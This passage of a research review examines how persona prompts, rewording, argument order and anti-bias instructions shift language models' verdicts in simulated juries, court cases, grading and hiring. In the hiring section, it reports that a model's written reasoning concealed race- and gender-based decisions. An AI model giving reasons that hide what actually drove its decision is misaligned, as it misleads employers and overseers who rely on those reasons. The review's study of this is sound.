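| The precaution is cheap, not costly | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Without personas, the models reacted too strongly to both cost and common practice. Personas reduced the overreaction to cost but increased it for common practice, to which the models then reacted almost twice as strongly as people did. These figures fit Arbel's conclusion that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters.

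A persona can also change how a model uses a rating scale. When models rated how much a seller's lie about reward points mattered to the buyer, they gave the highest rating 73 percent of the time without personas and 42 percent of the time with them. The personas may have changed the models' judgments, or may only have made them more willing to use the other numbers.

All of these comparisons average over many personas. They test whether the simulated public resembles the real public, but not whether Mary Alvarez answers like real women of her age and background. A lawyer who used her to predict one juror's reaction would be relying on something the experiments did not measure.

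### Simulated jurors

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases where the defendant had a plausible defence. In one case, the defendant stabbed her partner during a fight after he had sent her threatening messages. Each model played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged evenly from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each juror either acquitted the defendant or chose a charge from a list, and Wu converted these verdicts into a severity score from 0 to 15.

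The simulated juror's ideology strongly affected severity. Jurors were also generally harsher on defendants from an opposing background and more lenient towards those like themselves. Wu relates these patterns to research on real juries, including studies in which conservative jurors were more willing to convict. This is some evidence that the effects go in the right direction, but checking their size would require having real jurors with the same range of views decide the same cases.

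The design probably makes ideology matter more than it would in an ordinary trial, because the cases are deliberately contested. All the models and jurors agreed in only three of the 500. Some profiles also include a view about how to decide. For example, one liberal juror, a 28-year-old law firm assistant who attended Black Lives Matter protests, is described as "likely to emphasize defendant rights". A model that acquits more often as this juror may be following that phrase instead of inferring anything from her politics. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants and the jurors, so its stereotypes about who sympathises with whom may be built into them.

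Wu had the models check whether each verdict matched its reasons, and regenerated the decision if it did not. This removes the cases in which a persona changed only the reasons or only the verdict, which is another drawback for a court interested in the link between the two.

### Named Supreme Court justices

Telling a model only that it sits on the Supreme Court does not reproduce the justices' disagreements. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 32 models and 15 justices on one left-to-right scale by how they decided the Court's cases. The models were much closer together than the justices, and most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. A persona prompt naming a particular justice would have to produce the differences between justices that the general prompt did not.

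*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* presents such prompts, designed to help lawyers practise for oral argument. The simplest prompt told the model which justice it was and placed it in a Supreme Court hearing. Another added a manually written profile of the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning. A third kept the profile but said the justice was judging a student competition and should nitpick logical errors. The models then produced the justice's next question in hearings from 2024.

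Adding the profile did not noticeably change how adversarial the questions were, while the instruction to nitpick made every model more adversarial. The profile may have made little difference because the models already knew enough about the justices to need only their names. GPT-4o showed some sign of this, asking more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, in line with earlier research on the two men. It is also easier for a model to follow an instruction than to work out what to do from a description.

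Many of the simulated questions were convincing. When annotators compared pairs of questions for realism, the best simulator's questions won 56 percent of their comparisons, with ties counting as half, while the justices' real questions won 41 percent. The researchers warn against concluding that the models outperformed the justices, because the justices also make routine remarks that look dull in such a comparison.

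In a harder test, the researchers wrote statements in which the advocate raised political talking points that conflicted with a justice's known views, to see whether the simulated justice would object. The models pushed back less than 10 percent of the time. They could imitate a justice's manner of questioning but usually failed to defend the justice's convictions, so a lawyer who judged them by their tone would have missed the problem.

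The closest evidence on the justices' votes, rather than their questions, is a test by Zheng and colleagues, in which models showed some but limited skill at predicting votes from a profile of the justice. The researchers built each profile only from opinions the justice had written before the case, which they scored on 14 tendencies in legal reasoning. They left the justice's name out of the prompt, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memory of the real vote.

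### Expert personas

Users often tell a model that it is an expert, hoping for better answers. Factual questions are a good way to test whether this works because their answers are known. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions about law, medicine and other subjects. No role was significantly better than giving the model no role. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy substantially, but the researchers found no reliable way to pick it in advance.

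Later work found more benefit, though not consistently. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 27 sets of questions, including one on law. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but they sometimes lowered performance. With very specialised expert personas, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22 percent of the sets and better on half as many.

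Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy more, by almost 30 points in the worst case. The researchers scored each model by its worst result among twelve names or six colours, so chance alone would produce some apparent drops. However, a pooled analysis that did not select the worst result also found that these details reduced accuracy. Telling models to ignore irrelevant traits helped only the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more.

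Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested whether less educated personas knew less. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, which implies a gap of only about 3.5 points between an "uneducated" persona and one with graduate education. Real people with such different schooling would surely differ by much more on questions about physics or law. So a persona can exaggerate a group's opinions, as in the car dilemmas, and greatly understate the gaps in its knowledge. Simulated jurors may therefore follow a complicated instruction that real jurors would misunderstand.

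The effect of an expert persona also depends on the task. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study called PRISM, in which expert personas improved performance on tasks that depend on alignment training (the training that shapes how a model responds to users) but reduced it on tasks that require recalling knowledge. Telling a model "You are an experienced appeals judge" might therefore make its opinion more professional but its account of the precedents less accurate.

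### Strict and lenient graders

Many researchers use one model to grade another's answers. Grading is very different from deciding a court case, but it allows a precise test because the experimenter knows which verdicts are correct. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They repeated this under six personas, including a strict grader and a lenient one who forgives errors and awards partial credit. Each accuracy figure in the table covers 64,824 verdicts.

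| Grader and type of reply | No persona | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, short verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, long reasoning | 87.9% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short verdict | 86.8% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long reasoning | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, short verdict | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, long reasoning | 87.6% | 86.5% | 75.7% |

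Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed across the six personas, varying by only 0.08 points when it gave short verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points as a lenient grader, and Phi-4-mini lost about 12 as a strict one when it reasoned at length. A model's accuracy without a persona is a poor predictor of how much personas will affect it, since Phi-4-mini started out more accurate than Llama. Reasoning made Phi-4-mini much more sensitive to the personas overall, but Llama somewhat less.

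Laddha and colleagues treat Qwen3-14B's stability as resistance to manipulation. That is reasonable here, because each solution is either correct or incorrect and the verdict allows no partial credit. But the same measure may have penalized Llama for following the lenient persona, and a teacher who really wanted lenient grading would find Qwen3-14B unresponsive. Whether a court should want a model like Qwen3-14B depends on whether the persona is a legitimate instruction or an irrelevant influence.

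Accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change. If a model is right 89.4 percent of the time under each of two personas but makes its mistakes on entirely different solutions, its verdicts will differ on 21 percent of all the solutions. In a court, different people would lose their cases under each persona, even though the error rate was the same.

### Why Horvat's verdict did not change

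GPT-4o's choices about car crashes changed a lot when it was given a political persona, but it affirmed Horvat's conviction even when told to be a realist. Both experiments used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the decisions and the instructions.

How much an instruction changes a model's verdicts depends partly on how close the decision was to begin with. Suppose an instruction lowers a model's score for answer A by two points relative to answer B, at a temperature of 1. If the two answers were tied, the probability of A falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. If A was six points ahead, its probability falls only from 99.8 percent to 98.2 percent, and there is still an almost two in three chance that 25 runs in a row will all produce A. The instruction changes the scores equally in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only at verdicts would call it powerful when the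 answers were tied and useless when A was far ahead.

The car experiment averaged over thousands of dilemmas, so even if a persona changed only the close ones, the change would appear in the results. Wu's cases were designed to be contested. In Horvat's appeal, GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs without any special instruction, so the decision was probably not close. The graders' reference answers may also have given a capable model a strong reason to prefer one verdict, whatever its persona.

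The instructions also differed in content. Posner and Saran count ideology among the things that can lead a realist judge to disregard the law, but "You are a realist judge" does not specify one. "You are a progressive person" does, and the car dilemmas contained no precedent to constrain it. It also suggests which way to lean on social status, whereas realism does not suggest which way to lean in Horvat's case.

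An experimenter could test this explanation by telling GPT-4o to be a conservative realist judge in some runs and a progressive realist judge in others. This would require a case on which the model's verdicts are already divided and a judge's politics would clearly favor one outcome. If the two prompts produced different verdicts, the plain realist prompt probably failed because it gave the model no political direction. Comparing that difference with the one between real conservative and progressive judges on the same case would show whether the model was representing those judges accurately or exaggerating how much they differ.

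## How much do verdicts change when only the wording changes?

A conservative realist prompt and a progressive realist prompt might lead GPT-4o to different verdicts on the same appeal. Before attributing the difference to the prompts' politics, an experimenter would need to know how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is rerun or reworded.

### How often two runs disagree

Let *q* be the probability that a model affirms when it receives a given prompt. Two runs disagree if the first affirms and the second reverses, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*), or if the first reverses and the second affirms, which has the same probability. Therefore

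P(two runs disagree) = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The result is zero for a model that always gives the same verdict, and it peaks at 50 percent when *q* is one half. Even if a model affirms 90 percent of the time, two of its runs will give different verdicts 18 percent of the time.

When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes experiment, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts changed. The formula shows how many changes to expect if each verdict is a fresh random draw:

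| Defendant and precedent | Affirmed in the first experiment | Expected changes in 25 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat, Šainović | 100% | 0 |
| Horvat, Vasiljević | 80% | 8 |
| Vuković, Šainović | 96% | 2 |
| Vuković, Vasiljević | 72% | 10 |

Chance alone would produce about 20 changes, with a standard deviation of between three and four, so 24 is unremarkable. Posner and Saran reused the same 25 seeds, which should have reproduced the outputs, but the count suggests that this didn't work, because they got about as many changes as new seeds would have given.

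Almost all the expected changes come from the two versions with Vasiljević, the precedent that supports reversal. A lawyer who tried an ordinary prompt and a realist prompt once each on Vuković's appeal with that precedent would have a 40 percent chance of getting different verdicts, even if the word "realist" had no effect.

### Comparing two wordings

The same reasoning extends to paraphrases. If a model affirms with probability *q*₁ under one wording and *q*₂ under another, then

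P(verdicts disagree) = average run-to-run disagreement + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

Suppose a model affirms 90 percent of the time under one wording and 60 percent under another. Two runs of the first wording will disagree 18 percent of the time and two runs of the second 48 percent, an average of 33 percent. One run of each wording will disagree 42 percent of the time. The rewording changes the affirmance rate by 30 points but raises disagreement only nine points above that average. Counting changed verdicts is therefore a poor way to detect an effect, and it is better to run each wording many times and compare the affirmance rates.

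Rerunning the same prompts alone cannot separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from the effect of its wording. Suppose ten paraphrases of a neutral prompt have affirmance rates between 65 and 85 percent. A realist prompt with a rate of 70 percent is then within the range that rewording alone produces, even if that rate is measured over thousands of runs.

Most experiments on instructions do little to rule out the effects of incidental wording. Engel and colleagues, for example, used only four prompts, so an accident of wording might explain the small change that their dignity prompt caused in GPT-4. It is much less likely to explain the large change in o3-mini.

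### Hard cases at temperature 0

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They used 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts, all from cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked three models 20 times which party should win each case, with the temperature set to 0 to minimise variation in their answers.

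| Model | Questions on which the 20 verdicts differed | Verdicts that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 itself on 50 of the questions, and its verdicts differed on 28 percent of them. OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

The middle column counts a question as unstable if even one of its 20 runs dissents, so a model that favours one party 98 percent of the time would still be counted as unstable a third of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly unanimous on a disproportionate number of questions, and when a model splits 19 to one, two runs disagree only about 10 percent of the time. Gemini's instability on half the questions therefore does not mean that half of all litigants would get a different verdict on a second try.

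Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is unfair to the models on most questions, where chance played little or no part, but it fits the closest ones, except that the models also write an opinion. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one free speech case, all three models sometimes found that a restriction on business activity went no further than necessary and sometimes that it went too far.

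A court could not easily predict which cases carry this risk, because most of the instability was specific to a model rather than to the question. Only 24 questions produced mixed verdicts from all three models, though that is about twice as many as we would expect if the models' instability were unrelated. A court that knew which cases produced mixed verdicts from GPT-4o would still know little about which ones would do so with Claude.

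Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the usual chat window shows only one answer, so users can't see what other runs would have produced. They also suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in difficult cases. If they are right, judges will mostly consult it in the cases where its answers vary most.

### Asking the same legal question differently

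In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not help much, so Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and described the experiment in a separate opinion. Nielsen and colleagues report that the answers were less stable than that opinion suggested. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that such experiments have a "reliability gap", because small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can reverse the result. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions.

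The legal scholar Jonathan Choi ran the best-known test of this weakness. He took five questions that Arbel and another law professor, David Hoffman, had used to argue that models can interpret contracts, and produced 2,000 paraphrases of each. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that he found answers to be considerably sensitive to wording across different models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer. Five questions are a small sample of law, but 2,000 wordings of each are far more than anyone had tried before, and enough to show how widely a model's answers to one question can vary.

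Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's finding but deny that it counts against AI judges in general. They built a competing product, Arbitrus, which is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They report that it was perfectly consistent on a smaller version of Choi's test, but they have an obvious interest in that result. They also argue that consistency is a judge's highest purpose, so long as people can amend the rules, which makes Choi's test "the defining test of judicial qualification". But a program that ruled for the insurance company in every case would also pass the test.

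Purushothama and colleagues tried fewer wordings on many more questions. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation unit is a car "accessory". They put each question in nine formats. Some reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some offered lettered options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was, or was not, covered. The model gave the same verdict in all nine formats in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

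Much of that number probably reflects trouble with the word "not" rather than changing views about insurance. A model that ignored the dispute and answered "yes" or "A" to everything would find the person covered in five of the nine formats and not covered in four. The instruction-tuned, one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 disputes. Some of the formats are also hard for people, as the researchers acknowledge. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered" takes a moment to work out.

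Verdicts still varied without the confusing formats. The four most troublesome formats produced two thirds of the minority verdicts, but the models were unanimous across the other five only 33 percent of the time. A lawyer could exploit this by trying different wordings until one produced the verdict they wanted, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

The study provides little evidence about the best current systems. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the initial stage to test Newsom's suggestion that reading vast amounts of ordinary English teaches a model what words ordinarily mean. They also took the verdict from the first token of each answer, so no model could reason before deciding.

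### Better advocates and a different order

In a real dispute, the parties choose many of the words that reach the judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much this matters in 15 appeals that had divided judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, several of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases. Each set-up was given the same facts and one argument per side, with the two arguments always written by different models.

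The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if the advocates had made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won 63 percent of the time before one judge and over 90 percent before another. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the judges least affected, but the stronger advocate still won about two thirds or more of these contests before them.

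A good judge should respond to a better argument, so some of this effect is welcome, but the winners may have won because of their wording rather than their arguments. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made, then matched each one against a copy of itself without the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content matters, but the advantage was small. Most of what made one advocate more persuasive than another remains unexplained.

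Changing the order of the arguments is a cleaner test, because order should not affect a verdict. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Between 11 and 58 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. The researchers compare the changes with how often each model gave its most common verdict when it saw no arguments, which for one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 92 percent of the time. Reversing the order compares two runs, and either one can differ from the usual verdict. By the formula above, such a model can therefore disagree with itself in up to 15 percent of pairs, rather than 8 percent. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for five of the judges.

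| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Most that rerunning would change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 40% |

The experiment does not show that order matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same is true of five of the 20 set-ups. For most of the others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdicts changed more than rerunning would explain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two competing arguments may make a case closer than the bare facts do, which would also make the verdicts vary more from run to run. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order would have shown how much of the change was due to order.

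GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning also shows that a model can score low on persuadability and still be easily swayed. It had the lowest score of all 20 judges because the stronger advocate won only slightly more often than the weaker one. But when Suttle and Lillis gave it an argument for only one side, it abandoned its original verdict 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 11 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model apparently could not tell which of two arguments was better, so its choice between them was close to random.

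### Could the scoring be at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated prompt sensitivity by scoring answers too rigidly. A scoring program that accepts only the letter "B" marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes out the text of option B instead. With a different prompt template, the model may write the letter, so its accuracy appears to jump. The team tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates for each set. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

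Accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, as it could with the graders' personas. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers by hand, and the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 73 percent of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52 percent.

The criticism applies to some of the legal studies more than others. Purushothama and colleagues read verdicts from token probabilities, much like the scoring that Hua and colleagues fault. However, Purushothama's team compared the results with written answers by hand and preferred the token probabilities. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model, after its analysis, which party should win. Suttle and Lillis discarded only 35 of 24,000 verdicts as unclear. Scoring errors probably explain little of the variation in these last two studies, because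 one party's name is hard to mistake for the other's.

### Human judges vary too

The formula can also be applied to the US judges' affirmance rates in the war crimes experiment. It implies that two judges given identical papers would have disagreed about 24 percent of the time on average, compared with about 20 percent for two runs of GPT-4o, though the judges' figure comes from a very small group. Posner and Saran argue that anyone choosing between human and AI judges should consider how much their decisions vary as well as how good those decisions are.

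Unlike the random differences between GPT-4o's runs, the differences between judges partly reflect views that they can defend and that lawyers can learn about. No judge decided the same appeal twice, so the experiment did not measure how often judges would change their verdicts.

A litigant who dislikes a judge's decision has to appeal in public and explain what was wrong with it, whereas someone who dislikes a model's answer can ask again. If a model decides for one side 20 percent of the time, a person who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one answer for that side, and can show the court only that answer.

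### Newer models and unsettled questions

When the law is clear, some recent models' verdicts hardly change with the wording, as with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the car accident case. This is consistent with the results on split appeals, where the experimenters chose cases because judges had disagreed about them. It would be more interesting to know how newer models behave when there is no agreed answer.

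*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether a reply to an online post was persuasive, and repeated the experiment three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times in 90 percent of cases, and any two of its runs agreed about 93 percent of the time. That is fairly consistent, but no more so than GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model. MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same judgment all three times in only 59 percent of cases, so newer models are not always more consistent on matters of opinion.

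In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much four current models' choices changed when they reran the same prompt and when they reworded it. Each model chose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers recorded the guaranteed amount at which the model switched. They repeated each choice 50 times, then tried 37 rephrasings of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should not have mattered, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer.

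The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 varied by less than 0.04 tokens between runs and by almost nothing between rephrasings, leaving aside the fifth of the rephrasings that differed most. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied by 0.3 tokens between runs and by 0.9 between rephrasings. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the article's text calls it the most stable. A test that only repeated the same prompt would have missed most of Opus 5's variation.

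Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the other three models are steady because they calculate a gamble's average value. An even chance of 20 tokens is worth 10 on average, however the question is phrased. To test this, they looked at realistic scenarios in which models tended to avoid risk instead of maximising the average. When a bad outcome had a specific stated consequence, such as a bridge closure, the models stayed cautious and rewording hardly affected their choices. When the prompt left open whether to maximise the average or be cautious, rewording shifted their choices several times as much. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is steady when the situation lets it settle on any single rule.

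If the same holds in law, a model's verdicts should change least under a firm rule, such as a filing deadline with no exceptions, and most under a standard like "no more extensive than necessary". The mixed verdicts in the free speech case fit this prediction, although nobody has tested it by changing only the firmness of the law.

Some of this instability may be appropriate. In some scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the shift came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise a particular quantity. The experimenters counted this as an irrelevant change, but it is a normative instruction. When nothing else in the case determines the aim, a model that follows the instruction is doing what the user asked.

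### Steady but wrong, or steady and unresponsive

Repeating a question cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out the genes that met a stated statistical threshold. They returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some lists had no genes in common with the correct one. Purushothama and colleagues compare three other models to a stopped clock because they gave the same verdict on all 138 insurance disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

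The results on the hard appeals also suggest that steadiness is not a sign of good legal judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave mixed verdicts on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but agreed with the courts no more often. The courts' decisions are a weak answer key, since at least one judge dissented in every case, but a model with better legal judgment would probably still agree with them somewhat more often.

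Grimmelman and colleagues use the term "epistemic gap" for the wider problem that a method can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Their example is a flawless survey that asks cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. Models' readings of the ordinary meaning of an insurance policy should be compared with those of ordinary people, about 1,300 of whom had already judged the same 138 disputes. GPT-4 in its best format matched the majority in 83 percent of the disputes, even after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the most favourable cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched in 61 percent.

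We also can't learn much from a model's steadiness about whether it will follow instructions. If two runs never disagree, *q* is close to zero or one under the current prompt, but it could be different under another. GPT-4o was perfectly stable on Horvat's appeal with the Šainović precedent, and the realist instruction did not change its verdict. In the gambling experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the steadiest models, switched at the same point whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human being. Claude Opus 5, which was less steady, was more careful with a human's tokens than with its own. Neither model had instructions to be careful, but a user who thinks other people's money calls for more caution would have found Claude Opus 5 closer to that view.

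Nor is a steady model necessarily hard to influence, as the Claude models showed in the persona experiment by Costa and colleagues.

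## Do instructions hold up in realistic hiring, medical and military decisions?

An employer that screens job applicants with a model might tell it to ignore race and gender. An experimenter can measure compliance with this instruction more easily than with "be a realist", by submitting the same application under two names and checking whether the decisions differ. Such instructions worked well in an early test that used short descriptions of people, but less well in later tests with fuller material.

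### Short profiles

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make a job offer, approve a loan or grant parole. Each question described a person in about a paragraph, and "yes" was always the better outcome for that person. They varied only the person's age, race and gender, which gave them 9,450 questions.

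They measured discrimination in log-odds. If *p* is the model's probability of answering "yes" for a member of some group, and *p*₀ is its probability for an otherwise identical 60-year-old white man, then the group's score is roughly

score = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

A score of zero means no difference. If the white man's chance is 50 percent, a score of 1 means the other person's is 73 percent. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages because someone who already has a 95 percent chance can gain at most five percentage points, however strongly the model favours them.

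With no special instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers then added various instructions to the end of the question, and two worked especially well. One said that demographics must not influence the decision in either direction and warned of legal consequences. The other told the model to imagine a version of the profile with the protected characteristics removed. Each cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable decision to only 54 percent. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not reduced discrimination simply by giving everyone the same answer.

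Writing style also affected the scores. Emotional wording increased discrimination and a formal bulleted list reduced it, but no style came as close to removing the overall pattern as the best instructions did. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents, such as résumés or medical records, might change their conclusions.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed the names and pronouns in the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Most of the eight models they tested rated women and racial minorities moderately higher than men and white applicants. The general pattern persisted when they told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They didn't try this instruction on any other model.

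### Adding a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used more than 100 real résumés and changed only the name, pronouns and email address. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs about fairness. One was the legal warning that had worked for Tamkin's team.

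The realistic version of the prompt also named Meta as the employer, listed the job's locations and included the company's own description of its culture. The table averages the results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, Meta prompt | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt |
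|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

The models also favoured women over men, though usually by a smaller margin. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted passages from Meta's text that praised varied backgrounds and might have encouraged these preferences. Similar gaps appeared when the employer was General Motors or Palantir.

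Lower acceptance rates explain only a small part of the increase. A preference can affect more decisions when a model no longer accepts nearly everyone. Mistral's gap of 1.9 points in the simple test equals about 0.17 in log-odds. At the lower acceptance rate in the Meta test, the same 0.17 would produce a gap of about four points, but the actual gap was nearly 12. For Claude Sonnet 4, the change in acceptance rate would raise the gap to about two points, but the actual gap was 8.9. These conversions are rough because they treat all the candidates as a single group.

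No instruction worked best for every model. With Tamkin's legal warning, Mistral's gap in the Meta test was four points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions. Gemini's gap with the same warning was 11 points, about twice its gap under two of the other instructions. One of the four instructions was also a questionable test of neutrality, because it told the model to check whether a job requirement might "disproportionately exclude groups with protected characteristics", which a model could read as a reason to help those groups.

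Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed Gemini's racial gap in the Meta test and reduced GPT-4o's to about four points. But with an added instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, Gemini's gap returned to seven points. The acceptance rate again fell, from about 87 percent to 47 percent.

The models' written reasons did not reveal these preferences. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". It noted the military background and unpolished formatting both times, but treated them as minor concerns for Williams and as grounds for rejecting Baker.

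### Editing the model instead

Karvonen and Marks also changed the activations of the four models whose internals they could access, the Gemma models and Mistral. They ran the models on Tamkin's short profiles and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages for white and Black people gave them a direction associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. Then, while the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation **v** with

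**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **u** is the direction, scaled to length one, **v** · **u** is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If white profiles average 4 and Black profiles average 2, the edit sets every activation's position to 3. This removes differences between candidates along **u**, whereas the activation steering that Sauter and Schirmer tried on moral dilemmas pushes all activations the same way.

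With the edit, the average racial gap in the Meta test fell below one point for all four models. The directions came from short synthetic profiles but also worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that the method generalises. However, the anti-bias instructions remained in the prompt, so the experiment compares an instruction alone with an instruction plus the edit.

The paper reports that bias always stayed below 2.5 percent, but this is true only when results are averaged across the four instructions. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men. The edit also raised that model's acceptance rate from 48 to 67 percent for white candidates and from 59 to 67 percent for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but removing a preference for Black candidates does not explain why the model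 accepted more of them. An employer that used this edit would need to check how many candidates the model accepts as well as whether it treats them equally.

The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Most users of commercial models also cannot make this edit, because they can change the prompt but not the activations.

### Newer models

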